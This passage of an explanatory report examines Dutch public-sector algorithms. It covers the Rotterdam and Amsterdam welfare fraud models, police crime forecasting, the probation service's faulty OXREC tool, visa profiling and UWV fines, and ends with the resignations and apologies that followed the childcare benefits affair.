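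That same month, the state commission against discrimination and racism advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services and named DUO as an example, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). Amnesty would allow exceptions under strict conditions, including regular tests for discrimination. In 2024, Bruins had already rejected ending risk-based checks completely because he considered them necessary for effective enforcement. He promised that independent experts would test any new algorithm.

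## What did the welfare fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam show?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam used software to derive their scoring rules from earlier welfare investigations, whereas staff at DUO wrote theirs by hand. Rotterdam's model, used from 2017 to 2021, was only modestly better than random selection and gave higher scores to young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch. Amsterdam tried to avoid such faults with its model, Smart Check. During testing, its developers removed much of a bias against migrants. But when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

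### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the city's welfare fraud model, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account of the newsroom's investigation with the magazine WIRED, counts 315 input variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, financial problems and about twenty measures of language. WIRED's article, republished as Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), counts 54 variables based on caseworkers' opinions, such as how well someone could persuade others. The city also used the length of a person's last relationship and whether they played sports.

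The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree contained up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and gave the person a number depending on the answers. The software built 500 trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model combined each person's 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, so the same characteristic can affect people differently. A tree might go on to consider a woman's children and a man's language skills, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. This makes it very hard to explain to people why they scored highly.

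Officials ranked all recipients by score and referred people from the top 10% for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. The city also chose people at random and through themed checks, for example of all men in one postcode. It invited those selected to an interview. Formally, this was a re-examination of their benefit, and a fraud investigation required concrete evidence. In practice, some people only had to show bank statements, while investigators visited others at home. Investigators went through one mother's laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

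### What the model had to learn from

The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. Investigators had found a violation in about half of these cases, compared with about 21% when the city picked people at random. The data did not distinguish a deliberate fraudster from someone who had reported a new flatmate too late.

The inflated share of violations in the training data had little effect on the ranking, which depended only on whose score was higher. The selection of people for that data was a bigger problem. The city had investigated some of them because of anonymous tips or themed checks, so, as with the tax authority's model, past suspicions could end up in the model as signs of fraud.

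The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have contained about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the most important variable, and younger people received higher scores.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means its checks would uncover violations 50% more often, about 32 of every 100 checks would uncover one, compared with 21 under random selection, and 68 people would still be investigated without any violation being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the improvement was small for a system that used so much personal information.

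### How the journalists took it apart

Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for their models, and only Rotterdam provided everything needed to run one. The city first released the source code, the list of variables, its evaluations and a handbook. After long negotiations, and facing a possible court case, it also handed over the trained model. It refused to share the training data for privacy reasons, but sent charts of each variable in a web file. The journalists found the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the file's code. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident and asked the journalists to delete them. The journalists kept the data for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication.

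The journalists used the records for two kinds of test. One compared how often real groups scored above the high-risk threshold, much like the demographic parity test in the DUO audit. The other measured the effect of a single characteristic. For gender, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model, so any difference in the scores came from gender alone.

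When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set it to proficient. Parents were more than twice as likely as other people to rank as high risk, but most of that gap came from characteristics that often go with having children. Having one child had only a small effect when tested on its own.

The gender effect was also modest, with the model flagging women 1.25 times as often as men in the isolated test. When the journalists repeated the comparison of real groups using synthetic data, the model rated men as slightly higher risk, apparently because other characteristics raised their scores.

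Caseworkers' comments also affected the risk score. The software recorded any comment in a general observations field as 1 and an empty field as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the city used their notes to calculate risk.

WIRED showed how these effects add up by starting with a typical man and changing his details step by step until he became "Sara", an invented single mother. In the risk ranking, position 30,000 was the highest risk, and people above 27,000 could expect an investigation.

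| Profile | Places moved | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 30, born in Rotterdam | | 16,815 |
| Change to a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Add two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Make her single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Add trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The jumps look large compared with the small average effect of gender, probably because many recipients had similar scores, so a slight increase could move someone past thousands of people. The journalists also chose characteristics for the profile that they already knew would raise the score, so the table illustrates how the model worked but does not measure its effect on the average woman.

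The tests show that the model scored otherwise identical people differently because of gender, which is enough to require a justification from the city. They could not show whether the higher-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the results of individual investigations.

### Rotterdam's own auditors had already objected

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, had warned about the model two years before the journalists published. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that nobody could trace which ethical choices officials had made and that recipients could not properly see what role the algorithm had played in their invitation. It also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations.

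Days later, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this could be lawful. The city defended itself at first, and in 2021 the responsible politician, Richard Moti, insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output".

Rotterdam stopped using the model later that year. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. The code included a bias test that the city never ran, although officials said they had used similar tests. The city later accepted that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migration background.

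A panel convened by the non-profit Algorithm Audit thought a much narrower form of risk profiling could be acceptable. Its advice on Rotterdam's variables, set out in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), would allow a city to use missed appointments, reminders to supply information and certain household details, but not gender, postcode, literacy, psychological treatment, assertiveness or the number of children. The panel considered the type of model Rotterdam had used too complex to explain to the people it selected.

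The panel also accepted age, which is harder to defend. Age may well be connected to the circumstances a city needs to check, but in Rotterdam its effect was based on very few young people. Even after a list of variables is approved, it is therefore still necessary to test how the model uses them.

The panel was more open to profiling if the purpose was to help people correct their records. A letter offering help with a form does much less damage than a surprise search of someone's home, even if a city uses the same score to choose who gets each. But the city would have to be lenient about mistakes, not just write friendlier letters.

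A follow-up report by the audit office found more than sixty potentially risky algorithms in Rotterdam and weak internal supervision, according to the trade publication Gemeente.nu. The auditors mainly criticised officials for still making ethical choices that belonged to elected politicians.

### Ready-made scorecards in other municipalities

Many municipalities used simpler tools designed by others. More than twenty years ago, the benefits agency UWV made a fraud scorecard (*fraudescorekaart*) available nationally. Officials, including those in Amsterdam and Leiden, used it to score hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. The scorecard treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

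National use of the scoring method ended in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* revealed that several municipalities still had it in a separate program called DPS-Matrix. Four of them promised to stop using it after the journalists contacted them.

This patchwork also meant that whether people were exposed to profiling depended on where they lived. Members of parliament asked whether it created legal inequality when some municipalities gave up risk profiling to protect residents and others continued despite the risks (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

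### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. It assessed new welfare applications, whereas Rotterdam's model ranked people who already received welfare. A caseworker normally decided which applications to send to investigators, who could request bank records or visit an applicant's home. The investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city wanted a model that would send them fewer applications but a higher proportion with real problems. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

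*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint account by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes how carefully the developers worked. They used only 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose an "explainable boosting machine", which roughly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that officials could see what produced a score.

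The training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city responded to the council's comments by cutting the number of variables and dropping age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment because of its effect on people's fundamental rights. It considered the model disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

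A hypothetical example supports the council's argument. If 1,000 people apply and 30 of them commit fraud, a model that catches 24 fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will also send 97 honest people to investigators. The city went ahead despite the council's opposition. A summary on Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its opposition.

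### The bias tests and the correction

The developers first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for the Amsterdam investigation gives the results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
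| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model produced worse results for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, and for Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure so that no group would bear more than its share of needless investigations. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

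The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. For Western applicants, they did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

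As a side effect, the correction considerably widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. It also left full-time parents, who were already worse off than other applicants, even worse off. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide discrimination against groups such as migrant women.

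### Why the measures conflict

A result can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, even without any prejudice in the model. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for welfare, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women have made an error. In each group, a model finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications.

The model flags 240 men (160 rightly and 80 wrongly) and 170 women (80 rightly and 90 wrongly). It wrongly flags 10% of both the men and the women with correct applications, but it flags 24% of all men and 17% of all women.

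To flag 240 women as well, the city would have to add 70. Only 20 of the women not yet flagged have errors, so at least 50 of those added would have correct applications, and the rate of wrongful flagging among women would rise from 10% to almost 16%. The city could instead flag 170 people in each group and keep both wrongful rates at 10%, but it would then miss 110 of the 200 errors among men, compared with 20 of the 100 among women.

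Amsterdam's preferred measure would produce another result. The model wrongly flags 9% of all women and 8% of all men, so women fare slightly worse, but only because a larger share of them have correct applications.

When groups make errors at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot be unbiased by every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps between groups together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that reducing bias by one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another. Choosing which gap matters most is a political decision, but Amsterdam's city council learned of the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

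### The live pilot

Between the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran almost 1,600 real welfare applications through Smart Check. The model flagged those that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public algorithm register, an enforcement employee then checked whether each flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and someone from another department made the final decision.

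Smart Check led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. Both biases were the opposite of those in the first test.

The extra investigations probably arose because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applications. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, for instance, the gap would be 22%, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

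Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims reflect the promising tests after the correction, and the pilot contradicted them.

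### A useful failure or an unsuitable task?

One reading is that Amsterdam's responsible design worked because it exposed a bad tool in time to limit the damage. The city tested the model for bias before it affected anyone, tried it on a limited number of applications and stopped within months. Rotterdam used its model on real people for about four years.

Most of the credit belongs to the live trial, however. The first bias test had exposed a serious fault, but the correction seemed to fix it, and the later test results supported going ahead. Of the bodies the city had consulted, only the Participation Council told it to stop. The trial made a difference only because Groot Wassink was willing to act on a disappointing result.

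De Zwart argues instead that the city followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI and still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. He doubts that a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what individual citizens will do. Amnesty International (2023) argues that it is virtually impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination.

Being free of all bias is a demanding standard, which Amsterdam's caseworkers did not meet either. The stronger objection is that the models gave both cities little extra accuracy. Rotterdam used hundreds of intrusive variables and Amsterdam used a small, carefully chosen set, but both relied on past investigations that poorly represented the people they wanted to assess. One short pilot with a badly set cut-off cannot prove that prediction will always fail. But a city that wants to try again would need better evidence of who makes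 mistakes, for example from random checks, to justify another experiment on applicants.

Amsterdam has returned to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says the city chose to accept the old process and its biases. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare checks but has postponed it several times.

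## What has been found at the police, the probation service, the visa office and the benefits agency UWV?

The police used a crime forecasting map for ten years to decide where to patrol, without establishing how much it helped. The probation service advised judges using estimates of suspects' risk of reoffending, but two formulas were swapped and nobody noticed for about seven years. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs used risk scores to decide which visa applications to examine closely, profiling applicants by characteristics such as nationality and gender. UWV unlawfully tracked benefit recipients online, and in October 2026 journalists revealed an internal analysis in which people with non-Dutch surnames received far more than their share of UWV fines. None of the four bodies is known to have compensated anyone for these practices.

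### The police: forecasting crime by map square

From October 2015 the police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when certain crimes were likely. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted how many incidents of a particular crime had occurred in or around it over twelve weeks, and how many known suspects of that crime had lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a statistical method that weights each indicator and turns the total into a probability.

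A team could display up to four types of crime on the resulting map. Staff combined the map with other information, for instance from neighbourhood officers, and advised the team where to send people.

Until 2022 CAS also used neighbourhood statistics on income, age, household composition and socio-economic status, according to El Abassi and Van Weel's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de Minister* (2026), an exchange between an MP and the justice minister. Two neighbourhoods with the same crime figures could therefore have received different forecasts because one was poorer.

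El Abassi asked whether the police had used CAS for years without clear goals or measurable criteria for success. Van Weel replied that CAS had helped several teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear and the results of prevention are hard to measure. He did not say that the police had had such goals or criteria.

The system is hard to evaluate because when the police patrol a square that the map marks as high-risk for burglary and none follows, either the patrol worked or the forecast was wrong. But the police could have tested it by patrolling a random half of the high-risk squares and comparing them with the rest. The lack of a clear answer after ten years of use counts against the system.

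Critics also feared that CAS would send the police back to the same places. Suppose two squares have the same number of burglaries, but the police have patrolled one more heavily and identified eight suspects living nearby, compared with three near the other. CAS could then give the first square a higher forecast. The police would patrol it more and might identify more suspects there.

Reports from victims limit this effect, because people usually report a burglary whether or not the police patrol their street. When Van Weel described the data, he emphasised these reports and did not mention the indicator based on suspects' addresses. Reports also have a weakness, which the police acknowledge in the register: a neighbourhood where people rarely report crime may still need officers.

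Amnesty International warned that CAS could reproduce and reinforce existing prejudices. Van Weel answered that the forecasts were about areas, never about people or groups, and that officers always needed a separate reason to check someone. But he accepted that the forecasts might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods. As with the postcode rule in the invented city, this surveillance could put people with a migration background at a disadvantage even if no one scored them individually.

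The police said they had received no indication of actual discrimination. This is weak reassurance, since people stopped in the street could hardly know that the patrol was there partly because of a map.

The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, and the newspaper *NRC* reported in February 2026 that they had done so quietly. According to Van Weel, a stricter internal review showed that the criteria for CAS no longer met current standards, and fixing the problems would have taken more effort than the system was worth. He did not mention compensation. Deciding who should receive it would be difficult, because CAS scored places and left no list of affected people.

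The police had a second tool, RTI-G, that did score individuals, and from 2015 they used it to predict whether someone would become violent. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* reports, citing research by the journalism platform Follow the Money, that people with Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds consistently received higher scores until mid-2017. The police had never evaluated whether the tool worked. They withdrew it in August 2023 because they doubted its usefulness (NL Times, 2023).

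### The probation service: swapped formulas

Probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, such as whether someone needs treatment or should stay away from certain places. From 2018 they used OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, whenever they gave such advice. It used 13 characteristics, including age, sex, income and drug use, to estimate someone's chance of reoffending within two years. For reoffending in general, a chance of 30% to 50% counted as medium risk and anything higher as high risk. The service used the tool about 44,000 times a year, according to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*.

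In 2025 the justice inspectorate checked the program code. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) sets out three errors that had been in the software from the start:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This made prisoners' risk look too low and other people's too high.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been in prison. Because of the first error, these people got the right formula by accident.
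- In the calculation for general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the estimates for people with such problems were too low.

The tool was also a poor fit for the Dutch probation service. Its developers had derived the weights from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch officers also used it for suspects and for people who had never been to prison. A validation study in the Netherlands found that it overestimated the risk. The developers then lowered everyone's score in the same way but kept the Swedish weights.

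The study also found that OXREC was worse at telling reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Given one person from each group, the tool would score the reoffender higher about 75% of the time in the Swedish data and 68% in the Dutch data. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

Dutch officers also worked with different definitions for 11 of the 13 characteristics. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while in the Netherlands volunteering and looking after children counted too.

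The original tool had two more inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service did not want to score people by migration background, so everyone received 30.75% of the weight for it, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners with such a background. The software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, which made the estimates too low for people with conditions such as psychosis. All the weights should have been recalculated without the two inputs, because each weight depends on the others.

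### How many assessments were wrong?

The inspectorate simulated how often these problems changed the risk category. In the table, a category is "correct" if it matched the one the tool would have given had the service used it as the developers intended, whether or not the prediction came true.

| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
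| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reported that OXREC had allegedly never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate found that every estimated percentage was wrong, but many of the errors were too small to change the risk category. For general reoffending, underestimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points and overestimates by 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

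If the 21% error rate applied to all 44,000 uses, about 9,300 people a year would have received the wrong category for general reoffending. The real number could be quite different, because the inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of answers rather than recalculating real files, and some combinations are much more common than others.

A score that was too low might lead to too little supervision of a dangerous person, while one that was too high might contribute to a harsher sentence. The inspectorate did not investigate how much the scores had influenced probation officers or judges.

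Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and the service described the tool as a mirror for their own judgement. But the service also told staff in an internal podcast that their judgement without OXREC was no better than tossing a coin, which gave them a reason to defer to the score. The software did not show which answers had raised a score, so officers had little chance of spotting a mistake.

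### An early warning about discrimination

Two of the 13 characteristics, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, can act as proxies for a migration background. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that OXREC might lead to ethnic profiling. MPs raised the warning with the responsible minister, who replied that August (Dekker, 2020). The probation service decided that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or prevent it.

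The inspectorate found that the two characteristics used in OXREC could lead to discrimination and that the probation service had not taken the measures needed to justify using them. It did not establish that discrimination had actually occurred.

### Pausing the tool

The inspectorate informed the probation service's directors of its first findings in July 2025. The directors had the swapped formulas corrected that autumn but did not pause OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day parliament received the report. When an MP asked why this had taken so long, the state secretary said that staff first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of their advice (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). This may explain some of the delay, but officers kept using the tool for months after their directors knew it was faulty.

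While OXREC is paused, officers use a structured questionnaire and have colleagues check their advice. The service wants to bring the tool back once it has made the improvements. The state secretary expected to update parliament in the autumn of 2026.

In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary expressed regret about the wrong risk categories but did not offer compensation. He wrote that nobody could establish whether the errors had changed any advice, let alone a sentence, because a probation officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

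The point about cause is fair, but the service could still look for the people affected. Every advisory report gave the OXREC estimate, and the inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mentioned one. The service could recalculate the scores where it still has the answers and tell people whose category was wrong. Their lawyers could then judge whether the score had mattered.

The service still uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no errors in their software, but their labels can mislead. The "high" risk label starts at 19.6% in STATIC-99R, one of the three, but at 50% for general reoffending in OXREC. Officers see the STATIC-99R label without the percentage.

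### The visa office: profiling applicants

In April 2023 *NRC* and Lighthouse Reports revealed that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs had been profiling applicants for short-stay visas since 2015. The system estimated risk from characteristics including nationality, gender and age. High-scoring applications got a more intensive check, which could mean more questions and a longer wait. The journalists also reported that the ministry's data protection officer had warned the profiling could be discriminatory.

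The ministry replied that its staff, not the computer, decided on each application. Rotterdam defended its welfare model similarly, but neither defence resolves the objection that people were selected unequally. Officials may also look harder for a reason to refuse an application if they know it was rated high-risk.

Nationality is harder to exclude from visa profiling than in the other cases, because citizens of some countries need a visa and others do not. Under the human rights institute's guidance, the ministry therefore has a better argument for using nationality than the tax authority had, though it would still have to prove that the profile worked. Nationality rules do not justify scoring men and women differently.

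The disclosures showed that officials treated applicants differently during selection, but not how many people were refused a visa as a result. It is also hard for applicants abroad to find out whether they were affected, because they may see only a delay or a refusal. There is no known compensation scheme for them.

### UWV: tracking people online

People on unemployment benefit can generally stay abroad only for a limited holiday. To find those who stayed longer, UWV tracked where people were when they visited its websites. The current affairs programme *Nieuwsuur* reported in 2023 that the tracking was unlawful.

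UWV wrote in a letter about its systems that it had switched off a risk scan called "Stay outside the Netherlands" to protect privacy and process data lawfully. This left one risk scan for enforcement. In a magazine published with its 2023 annual report, UWV presented the affair as a useful lesson, saying its experience with the risk scan had made the idea of fairness more concrete. UWV is not known to have compensated the people it tracked.

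### UWV: fines and surnames

On 5 October 2026 the newspaper *AD* and the television programme EenVandaag published a joint investigation into UWV's fraud unit, which has about 600 staff. They had obtained an internal analysis that UWV's board had held since December 2025. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the analysis sorted 1,682 case files by whether the person had a Dutch or non-Dutch surname.

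| Region | Share of files with a non-Dutch surname | Share of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Alkmaar, Amsterdam and Utrecht | 44% | 74% |
| South, including Heerlen and Eindhoven | 36% | 71% |

These figures imply that people with non-Dutch surnames received about 3.6 times as many fines per file in the first region, and about 4.4 times as many in the south. Their fines were also higher. In the south, their fines made up 98% of the total amount, but that region had fewer files, so a few large fines could have had a big effect on that share.

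Staff investigated these people and decided whether to fine them, so the analysis is about human decisions, not a model. Several MPs nevertheless compared the case with the childcare benefits affair and DUO. One MP, Mariëtte Patijn, said the problem this time was UWV's own people and not a system that selected wrongly by accident. The difference from DUO is smaller than this suggests, because DUO's employees had also widened the gap that its score created.

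### What a surname can show

A surname is an imprecise measure of origin. Someone may have taken a partner's name, and many people with roots in Suriname or the Caribbean have Dutch surnames. Such errors would usually make a real gap between groups look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain differences this large.

The more serious problem is that the two groups' files may have involved different offences. It is not publicly known which files the researchers compared. Suppose UWV has 100 files, 44 of them on people with non-Dutch surnames, and it fines everyone with a fake employment contract but only one in ten people who reported a change too late.

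| Surname | Fake contracts | Late reports | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 24 | 20 | 26 |
| Dutch | 6 | 50 | 11 |

People with non-Dutch surnames would receive 26 of the 37 fines (70%), even though UWV treated everyone with the same offence equally. The reported figures therefore do not prove discrimination in fining.

They do not rule out discrimination at an earlier stage. In the example, UWV might have found more fake contracts among people with non-Dutch surnames because it looked for them in that group. A proper study would compare cases with similar offences, amounts and past conduct, and examine how each investigation began. The analysts recommended further research, but UWV did not carry it out.

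Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026) reports that UWV told the news agency ANP the data and method were unsuitable for drawing conclusions. That is a reasonable description of the analysis, but a poor reason for not pursuing the matter for ten months. UWV pointed to a wider study by an outside firm, due at the end of 2026. Sources inside UWV told the journalists that this study mainly concerned differences between offices, and UWV refused to let them see the assignment.

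### "Country of origin"

The journalists also obtained a 2015 work instruction for detecting employment contracts that existed only on paper. Its list of risk characteristics included the applicant's country of origin. In *De berichtgeving over discriminatie bij de afdeling Handhaving van UWV*, the MPs Bamenga and Neijenhuis (2026) asked the minister about pregnancy as another characteristic on the list.

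UWV says it never used country of origin to select anyone and removed it in July 2020. In the updated document, however, the words were only crossed out with a thin line and still legible. UWV blamed careless administration and promised to delete the passage.

*AD* reported that when a court asked about the instruction, UWV wrote that it did not use risk characteristics at all. But the instruction listed such characteristics and described how to use them. This gives the court good reason to doubt UWV's assurances, though it does not prove that an investigator ever selected someone by country of origin. Ayhan Kara, the lawyer who obtained the uncensored version, was considering a criminal complaint.

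Staff accounts also suggest discrimination in UWV's enforcement unit. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) quotes Minke van den Berg, who worked in the unit's personnel department and said departing colleagues had told her that people with foreign names received extra screening. Others described managers born abroad being called the "Arab League", and an investigator who said the solution was to throw all Moroccans out of the country. About ten current and former employees spoke to the journalists. Their accounts cannot show how common such behaviour was, but they make it harder to assume that the fines have an innocent explanation.

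### The new chairman's apology

Abdeluheb Choho, who had become UWV's chairman on 1 September, called it reprehensible that some staff still made discriminatory remarks to each other. He apologised to everyone who felt discriminated against or had experienced racist treatment. UWV did not admit that any fine had been discriminatory, and it offered no compensation with the apology.

The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, demanded a thorough investigation. *AD* reported that he had learned of the analysis only after the paper asked questions, while UWV said it had informed the ministry in January.

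MP Jimmy Dijk asked whether the minister would have UWV's decisions from the past five years rechecked (Dijk, *Het bericht ‘Discriminatie en racisme binnen afdeling handhaving bij UWV'*, 2026). Such a review could identify people who deserve a refund, which a comparison of surnames cannot do.

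## Who apologised, who resigned and was anyone punished?

The state secretary responsible for the tax authority resigned over the childcare benefits affair in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The cabinet and the country's highest court for benefit disputes have both apologised to the parents. Nobody has stood trial. Prosecutors found no crime to investigate. An appeal court later saw grounds to suspect criminal discrimination but ruled that the tax authority was immune from prosecution because it is part of the state.

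### What ministers said they knew

Menno Snel resigned on 18 December 2019, three weeks after *NRC* reported that he had withheld documents. Frans Weekers, who held the same post when the CAF team started, had resigned in early 2014, but over a new bank account rule that delayed many people's benefits.

A year after Snel left, the House of Representatives committee published *Unprecedented injustice*, based partly on hearings in November 2020. Weekers testified that he did not know the tax authority was stopping benefits for whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. His successor, Eric Wiebes, said much the same.

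Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister until 2017, had received several warnings. A memo in early 2013 told him that parents at one agency had to repay large sums, and he asked no further questions. Victims wrote to him in December 2013 and June 2014. He said he had not realised that the project he approved to tackle bad childminding agencies would mostly hurt parents whose paperwork was imperfect. Prime Minister Mark Rutte conceded that his ministerial committee's tough line on fraud may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

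The committee concluded that no leading politician or official had recognised how serious the problems were or taken responsibility for the whole affair. It also held parliament and the courts partly responsible. Its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so the report that brought down the cabinet was mainly about debt recovery and ministers' failure to act, with very little about algorithms.

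### What the resignations cost

Asscher resigned as Labour Party leader on 14 January 2021, two months before a general election. The cabinet resigned the next day, which DutchNews (2021) described as a gesture meant to show responsibility.

Resigning did little harm to Rutte's career. He stayed on as caretaker prime minister, his party won the most seats in March 2021, and on 10 January 2022 he began a new term with the same four coalition parties. Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister during the last years of the affair, became a deputy prime minister. Snel's and Asscher's careers suffered more, although in 2022 the Netherlands nominated Snel to run the eurozone's bailout fund.

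The resignation showed that the cabinet accepted the committee's criticism, and voters could judge the cabinet soon afterwards. But the election was already due, and people vote on many issues. The government had promised at least €30,000 to each affected family before the cabinet fell, so the resignation did not secure that promise.

### The apologies

In a letter, the Dutch cabinet (Kabinet) expressed deep shame and apologised to all affected parents and their children. It acknowledged the families' financial problems and the emotional harm of not being heard or believed. The Raad van State (2021) apologised in a letter to parliament on behalf of its judicial division. The table lists three more apologies, narrower in scope, from this and other cases.

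| Who | When | To whom | Wrong admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | 2017 | Only those CAF 11 parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit | It had stopped benefit to which they were entitled |
| Cabinet | After the committee's December 2020 report | All affected parents and their children | Harsh rules, biased treatment, a lack of humanity and a failure to respond to warnings |
| Judicial division of the Council of State | 19 November 2021 | Parents harmed because it kept to its strict line for too long | It could and should have changed course earlier |
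| Education minister, for the cabinet | 1 March 2024 | Students affected by DUO's checks | Indirect discrimination |
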